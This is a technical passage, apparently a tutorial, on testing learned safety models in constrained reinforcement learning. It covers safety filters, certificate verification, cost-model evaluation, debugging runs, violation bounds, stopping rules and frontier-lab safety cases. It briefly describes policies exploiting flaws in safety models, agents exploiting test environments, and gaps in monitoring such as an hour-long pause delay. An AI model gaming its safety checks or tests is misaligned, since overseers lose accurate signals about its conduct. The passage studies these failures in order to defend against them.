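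To deal with this shift, the researchers also test the finished filter with the fixed controller it will supervise. They start each run from a newly drawn state and count the runs that fail. If 2 of 50 runs fail, the true failure rate is at most about 12%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds even if the safety model is inaccurate, but it no longer holds if the controller changes, as a policy does throughout training.

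A safety model guaranteed to be correct in 94% of all states could still be wrong in nearly every state close to another vehicle. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a guarantee that covers only the states the model accepts as safe. The designer chooses a confidence level and a tolerable share of unsafe states among those accepted, and the method calculates how high a state's predicted value must be for the model to accept it. If the cutoff is fixed in advance and 299 randomly drawn accepted states all turn out to be safe, the designer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of accepted states are unsafe. However, a policy could still spend most of its time in those unsafe states.

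The margin also does not improve the model's gradients. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) describes subtracting the same amount from every prediction, which leaves the gradients unchanged. This preserves good gradients, but a critic that pushed the policy towards a hazard before the subtraction will still do so afterwards.

The same idea can cover several steps ahead. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts conformal intervals around a learned model's predictions of the next state, then calculates which states the system could reach over a fixed number of steps and checks whether they are all safe. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains the outcome with a chosen probability but need not be close to the full set of reachable states. Rare outcomes may lie well outside the conformal set.

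### Counterexamples and proofs

A computer can check some safety models for every state. A *safety certificate* is a function h that is at least zero in the states it declares safe. Wang and colleagues require that none of these states break a safety rule, and that from each of them some sequence of actions keeps the system among them forever. Checking every possible future is impossible, but for a smooth h, the second condition can usually be established by showing that everywhere on the boundary, where h = 0, some permitted action stops h from falling.

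Suppose a car is p metres from a wall, approaches it at v metres per second, and can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second. A learned safety function might be h = p − 0.5v. At 0.6 metres from the wall and 1.2 metres per second, h is zero, which counts as safe. But the car needs v²/2 = 0.72 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall. A test set of mostly slow driving would probably not contain this case. The function p − v²/2 passes the boundary check because it stays constant under full braking.

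*Counterexample search* looks for states where the function violates the conditions for a safety certificate. A program can start from many random states and repeatedly adjust each one to make the violation worse. A confirmed counterexample proves that the function is not a valid certificate, and developers can add it to the training data and retrain. If the search finds none, the function could still be invalid unless the search has covered every state.

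*Formal verification* covers them all, usually for a *control barrier function*, a certificate with a condition on how fast h may fall. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, require that in every state declared safe, some permitted action satisfies

rate of change of h + αh ≥ 0,

where α was 1 in the experiments. If h is 0.5, it may fall at a rate of up to 0.5. At zero, it may not fall at all.

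The method divides the state space into small regions (triangles in two dimensions). For each region, it calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the equations of motion. If even the least favourable bounds satisfy the conditions, the whole region passes. If even the most favourable bounds violate them, the region contains a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits the region along its longest edge and tries again. For example, an unsafe region passes if the bounds place h between −0.3 and −0.1 throughout it, but has to be split if they place h between −0.2 and 0.4.

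Vertovec and colleagues verified every network in their benchmarks. The largest, with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds to verify, while dReal, an established solver for logical formulas with nonlinear arithmetic, ran out of time. On two smaller networks where dReal did finish, their method was more than 300 times as fast. The slowest case took 36 minutes and used about three million regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 units.

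The benchmarks had few dimensions. The cart-pole task, in which a cart carries a hinged pole, had four. Dividing each dimension into ten parts gives 10,000 regions for cart-pole but ten billion for the overtaking task, which has ten dimensions. Splitting only where necessary helps, but the method still seems far from handling a robot with dozens of lidar readings. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that the solvers used in most earlier work scale poorly to deep networks, and that most methods assume full knowledge of the system.

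A proof applies only to the equations used to model the system, so one that is correct for a dry floor can be useless on a wet one. A proof also doesn't detect excessive caution, since a function that is negative everywhere passes every check by classifying no state as safe. The team should therefore measure how much of the state space the certificate classifies as safe. These proof methods don't apply to an ordinary cost critic, because it estimates an average cost to compare with a budget, not whether the system will stay safe permanently.

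### Tests for text

A cost model for text can't be checked against equations of motion, so a team has to test it on examples. Pairs of prompts that share an alarming word can show whether the cost model reacts to the word itself, as the one in Safe RLHF appeared to do. For example, "How do I shoot a portrait at night?" could be paired with "How do I shoot someone and get away with it?" Because the cost model scores replies, each pair needs a full answer to both prompts and a refusal of the harmful one. Without the full answer to the harmful prompt, all the replies would be safe, and a cost model that rated everything safe would pass.

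If the harmless answer often scores higher than the harmful one, changing the threshold will not help. The pairs test only the words that someone thought to include and miss harm expressed in ordinary vocabulary.

The team should then compare the cost model's verdicts with human labels on replies like those it will score. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. If people judge 90% of replies safe, a cost model that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

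κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For the model that passes everything, both agreement figures are 90%, so κ is 0.

The share of passed replies that are really safe is also misleading. Pandit and colleagues compared two cost models on 1,000 replies written by the Safe RLHF language model. Their own cost model passed 786 replies, of which people judged 714 safe. Safe RLHF's cost model passed 94, of which 86 were safe. The share was about 91% for both, but Safe RLHF's cost model rejected most of the safe replies, while Pandit and colleagues' cost model passed many more unsafe ones. At least 714 of the 1,000 replies were safe, so Safe RLHF's cost model passed at most 12% of the safe replies. At most 286 were unsafe, and Pandit and colleagues' cost model passed 72 of those, or at least a quarter. Safe RLHF's cost model passed 8 of them,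 or at most 11%.

Human labels are also imperfect. The annotators for Safe RLHF agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time. Several people should therefore label the same replies, so that the team can compare how often the cost model disagrees with people and how often people disagree with each other. Some of these replies should come from the language model when it was optimised for low predicted cost, since random replies may not contain the kinds of harm that the cost model misses.

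## Trial runs before large-scale training

A safety model that passes every test on its own can still fail once the policy and the multiplier λ start changing during training. A team can look for these failures in short runs that combine all three, using a simulator that reports the true cost, before paying for a long run or risking damage to a robot.

### Environments with known answers

The trials that need the least computation use problems small enough to solve by hand. *DEBUGGING RL*, a checklist from the developers of the machine-learning library PyTorch, starts with toy problems whose best possible return is known, because a failure there reveals extreme bugs. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* documents a set of such problems, called *probe environments*, included in its open-source training library. The simplest has one observation, one action and a reward of 1, so the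 critic should learn a value of 1. If it doesn't, the fault is in the critic or its training code, since the policy has no choice to make.

A team can test a cost critic in the same way by replacing the reward with a cost. If each episode lasts one step and has a cost of 1, the correct estimate is 1. If the estimate climbs towards 100 with γ = 0.99, the code is ignoring the end of the episode and adding future costs.

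A two-step episode can expose indexing errors. If the first step has a cost of 0, the second has a cost of 1 and γ is 0.9, the critic should estimate discounted costs of 0.9 and 1. If the code stores each cost one step too early, the critic learns 1 and 0. If it stores them one step too late, the cost of 1 is lost and both estimates are 0. Estimates of 0 and 1 suggest that the code treats the first step as the end of the episode. Safety Gym returns each cost with the next observation, which makes such mistakes easy to make.

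Testing the multiplier requires a trade-off. Let the agent choose a number x between 0 and 1 at each of 100 steps, with a reward of 2x − x², a cost of x and a budget of 25 per episode. Without a constraint the best choice is x = 1. With it, the best choice is 0.25, and λ should settle at 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. Wrong answers are informative here too:

- If x goes to 1 while λ keeps rising, the policy's objective probably adds the penalty instead of subtracting it.
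- If x goes to 1 and λ to zero, or x goes to 0 and λ keeps rising, the update for λ probably has the wrong sign.
- If x settles at about 0.39, the code is probably comparing discounted costs (γ = 0.99) with an undiscounted budget.
- If x is correct but λ is not, the program may be rescaling rewards, which is harmless unless someone copies λ to another program.

A filter needs a separate small test problem, such as one where the filter reduces any action above 0.4 to 0.4, the best action is 0.2 and the policy starts at 0.9. If the policy stays at 0.9, the critic is probably flat above 0.4, a problem that Markgraf and colleagues describe, and adding a penalty for the filter's corrections should fix it.

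Language models can be tested on problems almost as simple. AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* starts with a task where the correct answer is always the same digit. In the next task, the answer depends on the prompt (the answer to 1 is 2, to 2 is 3, and to 3 is 1). Later tasks involve arithmetic and moving around a grid over several turns. AgileRL recommends moving to the next task only when accuracy is high and stable. A team could add a constraint by rewarding the digit 3, assigning it a cost of 1 and setting an average cost budget of 0.2. The model should then answer 3 about a fifth of the time.

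These problems reveal mistakes in the code, but they are much too simple to show whether a safety model will stay accurate as the policy changes. The gains that keep λ steady on them may not suit a robot.

### Replacing one part at a time

Once the code gives the right answers, the team can run the real task at small scale. If something goes wrong, the team can remove one part, or replace it with a version known to be correct, and train again.

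Suppose a car averages 40 hazard steps against a budget of 25, although the learned cost model estimates 25. The team first trains with the simulator's true cost everywhere the learned cost was used. If the average drops to 25, the learned cost caused the excess. The team can then put the learned cost back in the policy's objective while still using the true cost to update the multiplier λ. If the average stays at 25, the excess came mainly from the learned cost's effect on λ, and measuring cost directly for that update may be enough. If training with the true cost made no difference, the problem is more likely to be the policy update, λ or the units of the budget.

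Freezing λ at its recent average shows whether the feedback loop causes swings in cost. If the swings stop, the team should change how λ is updated. If they continue, the critic or the size of the policy updates is a more likely cause. The average cost in this test is not very informative, because a fixed λ often can't hold the cost at the budget. For example, a tiny change in λ can switch the best policy from always taking a risky shortcut to never taking it.

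If violations increase sharply when the team removes the filter, the policy depends on it, as the simulated Crazyflie's did when the penalty for corrections was small. No change may mean that the policy has learned to be safe or that the filter was never connected properly, so the team should also check how often the filter intervened. The team should run this test in a simulator, because the unfiltered policy could damage a real robot.

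For text, there is no true cost to substitute for the learned cost model. A team can instead invent a rule that a program can check, such as a ban on naming a certain city, and train a cost model on labels from that rule using the same code as for real harm. The program then supplies the true cost. This tests the training process but not whether the real cost model measures harm accurately.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
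|---|---|---|
| True cost is over budget, but λ falls or stays at zero | Different units; wrong sign in the update for λ; underestimation | Log the exact number compared with the budget, then use the measured cost instead |
| λ keeps rising, but cost does not fall | Wrong sign in the policy's objective; a critic that ranks actions wrongly; an impossible budget | Use the true cost; then train on cost alone to find the lowest achievable level |
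| Cost swings around the budget | Delay in the multiplier loop; noisy cost measurements; a slow critic | Freeze λ; use larger batches; use the true cost |
| Predicted cost falls while true cost rises | The policy exploits errors in the safety model; distribution shift | Freeze the policy and retrain the safety model on its data, then resume training and see if the gap returns |
| The agent stands still | λ is too high; the filter blocks useful actions; the task itself is too hard | Set λ to zero; remove the filter; do both |
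| Average cost is within budget, but a few episodes are very costly | The constraint allows it; the safety model is wrong in rare states | Replay the costly episodes and compare predicted with true cost at each step |

Testing parts separately can miss faults that mask each other. If both the critic and the filter underestimate the same danger, correcting either one may appear to have no effect or to fix the whole problem, depending on which actions the policy tends to take. Three parts with two versions each give only eight combinations, so a team can often test them all on a small task.

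Each combination needs several runs. If the average cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two versions with three runs each has a standard error of about 8, so an apparent improvement of 15 could easily be luck. With ten runs each, the standard error is about 4.5.

### Benchmarks and the choice of robot

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are useful for the next stage because their tasks are harder than toy problems but still return the exact cost. They also have published results to compare against. If a team's own version of CPO does much worse than the published one on the same task, the team should look for a bug before drawing conclusions about its new safety model.

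A method that does well on one simulated robot may do badly on another. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with more robots, including arms, a drone and several legged robots, and offers 72 combinations of robot, task and constraint. It compares seven safe learning methods, all built on TRPO with the same network size and a cost target of zero. The methods are Lagrangian, related to CPO, or *hierarchical*, the paper's term for methods that correct the policy's actions with a separate layer like that of Dalal and colleagues.

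On the robot arms, the hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety, while the Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task. On robots with legs or linked bodies, the Lagrangian methods were the safest but earned mediocre rewards, and the hierarchical methods had trouble learning to be safe, especially on the four-legged Ant. The CPO family earned high rewards on every robot but was less safe on the more complex ones.

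The safety model itself partly explains the ranking. Zhao and colleagues found that Dalal and colleagues' linear approximation of cost worked very well on the drone and the three-jointed arm, but was too inaccurate for Ant, where costs rose significantly. The cost target may also have affected the ranking. With a target of zero, λ can never fall, which could explain some of the ordinary Lagrangian method's low rewards.

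The overall ranking is less clear. Zhao and colleagues write in their summary of the whole benchmark that hierarchical methods can reduce cost more than the others, but these methods were the least safe in a closer comparison on four test suites. The results for particular robots are therefore more useful than any general ranking. A team that plans to train a walking robot would do better to run its trials on a robot with legs, even if a wheeled one would be quicker to simulate.

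Harder hazards also help to tell methods apart. Zhao and colleagues replaced eight fixed hazards with eight "ghosts" that move slowly towards the robot, and the gap in cost between two of the Lagrangian-type methods grew. They also report that most methods learned safer behaviour with ghosts, but they measured this relative to unconstrained TRPO, whose cost had risen. If TRPO's cost goes from 50 to 100 and a safe method's goes from 10 to 12, the safe method's relative cost falls from 0.20 to 0.12 even though it causes more harm. Logging the actual cost as well as the ratio makes such an increase visible.

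### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose a finished policy completes n independent episodes without a violation. If the true probability of a violation is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 episodes without a violation, the bound is about 0.3%. A large training run may last a million episodes, and about 3,000 of them would include a violation at that rate. To lower the bound to three in a million, the team would need a million episodes without a violation, as many as in the training run itself. A single violation in 1,000 episodes raises the bound to about 0.47%, and two raise it to about 0.63%.

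The episodes also have to be independent. If a team trains five policies and tests each for 200 episodes, it has 1,000 episodes but only five training runs. If none of the five policies is unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next run produces an unsafe policy is still 45%. With ten runs and no unsafe policies, the bound is 26%. This is a serious problem for the many experiments in constrained reinforcement learning that use three to five runs per method.

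The calculation is even less reliable when the agent is still learning, because its policy changes after the trial. Suppose the violation rate is 0.01% at first. A trial of 1,000 episodes would have about a 90% chance of showing no violations. If the agent discovers a shortcut that earns more reward after 200,000 episodes and the rate rises to 1%, the remaining 800,000 episodes will include about 8,000 violations, far more than the bound of 3,000. The rate can also fall, since many agents become safer as they learn.

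Starting trial episodes in dangerous situations gives more information for the same effort. If a tenth of normal episodes include a close approach to a hazard, and 1,000 trials started from such approaches produce no violations, those episodes add at most about 0.03 percentage points to the overall violation rate. The other nine-tenths still have to be tested separately. The team can also record how close each episode came to a violation, to distinguish a safe episode with 2 centimetres to spare from one with 2 metres.

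### From small runs to large ones

Some evidence suggests that a small run can reproduce the *kind* of failure seen in a large one. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a fault that engineers first saw in long, distributed training runs of language-model agents that used external tools. They then found the same pattern in deliberately small tests with an open-weight model. The tests were too short to establish when the fault appears or how bad it becomes.

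The GUARD results are a reason for caution about extrapolating from small trials. Zhao and colleagues found no clear trend in reward or cost as robots became more complex, and the CPO family's safety deteriorated only past a certain level of complexity, so a team that had tested only simpler robots would have had no warning. MANIGUARD compared simulated and real robot arms and found that the kinds of failure matched much better than the violation rates. This also suggests that trial results may not fully carry over, although the comparison concerns a change of environment rather than scale.

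A short trial also gives the policy little time to exploit a flawed safety model, so it helps to train a small policy well past the point where its reward stops improving. A team can also check its forecasts on intermediate-sized runs. Suppose true cost exceeds predicted cost by 1 after 100,000 steps and by 2 after 300,000. If the gap keeps doubling each time the number of steps triples, it should be about 4 after 900,000. If it is 10 instead, the team has little basis for predicting what will happen after ten million steps.

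Developers of large language models already use smaller runs as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. The company evidently considered such runs useful, but its decision doesn't show whether they correctly predicted the larger one.

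### What to log and when to stop

In the fault that Microsoft describes, the usual averages of loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence stayed steady while extreme updates became more common. After an agent calls a tool, it has to respond to text from outside, and the reference policy often gives its responses a very low probability. The learner weights updates by the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability. An increase from 0.20 to 0.21 gives a ratio of 1.05, but an equal increase from 0.001 to 0.011 gives a ratio of 11. The noise in the update grows with the square of the ratio, so a few tokens with high ratios can dominate it.

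Microsoft addresses this by tracking the 95th percentile of |r|, where r is the logarithm of this ratio for each token. It measures text before and after tool calls separately because ordinary text could otherwise mask a change after tool calls. In the small tests, the upper tail of |r| grew steadily after tool calls but not in ordinary text, and restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

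A second signal is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, which estimates how many equally weighted samples the batch is equivalent to. For a thousand samples of weight 1, it is 1,000. If one of them has a weight of 100 instead, it falls to about 110. Microsoft treats the effective sample size as supporting evidence because it depends heavily on how the batches are put together.

These tests included no safety model or multiplier, but it makes sense to separate costs in the same way. A cost model trained on ordinary conversation is probably least reliable on text that follows a tool call, and λ responds only to the average cost. A constrained run should therefore log predicted and true cost for each type of situation, including the mean, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the worst episode. It should also log every proposed and executed action, the value of λ, and the exact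 number compared with the budget when λ is updated.

The team should set the rule for stopping the run before it starts, because a bad result is easy to explain away once the run has cost a lot of money. The rule has to allow for noise. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a run with 500 checks will almost certainly have at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces that chance to about 5% if the checks are independent, but delays the response to a real problem by one check. Even that delay may be too long for a robot moving near people, so crossing the limit on a dangerous event has to trigger an immediate automatic stop.

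Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for language models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing by default is sensible when a serious problem may take days to investigate, but an agent could keep working for about an hour before the pause. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

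If the team returns to an earlier version of the policy after a stop, it also has to restore λ, the safety model, the stored data and any observation scaling from the same point in training. Combining an old policy with a new λ could restart the oscillation.

### Safety cases for training runs

Industries where accidents can be catastrophic, such as aviation and nuclear power, require a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation.

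The documentation would cover how training discourages harmful behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers would review training data both manually and automatically, adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

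According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, someone from outside the training team would also write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. The training team would have to respond to it, and each of the senior managers reviewing the case could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. A newly discovered flaw that undermined the case would trigger a plan to pause every run that relied on that case. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

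The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the full list much better than current practice but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. For a robot with a safety filter, this would mean investigating the actions the filter blocked as well as any collisions.
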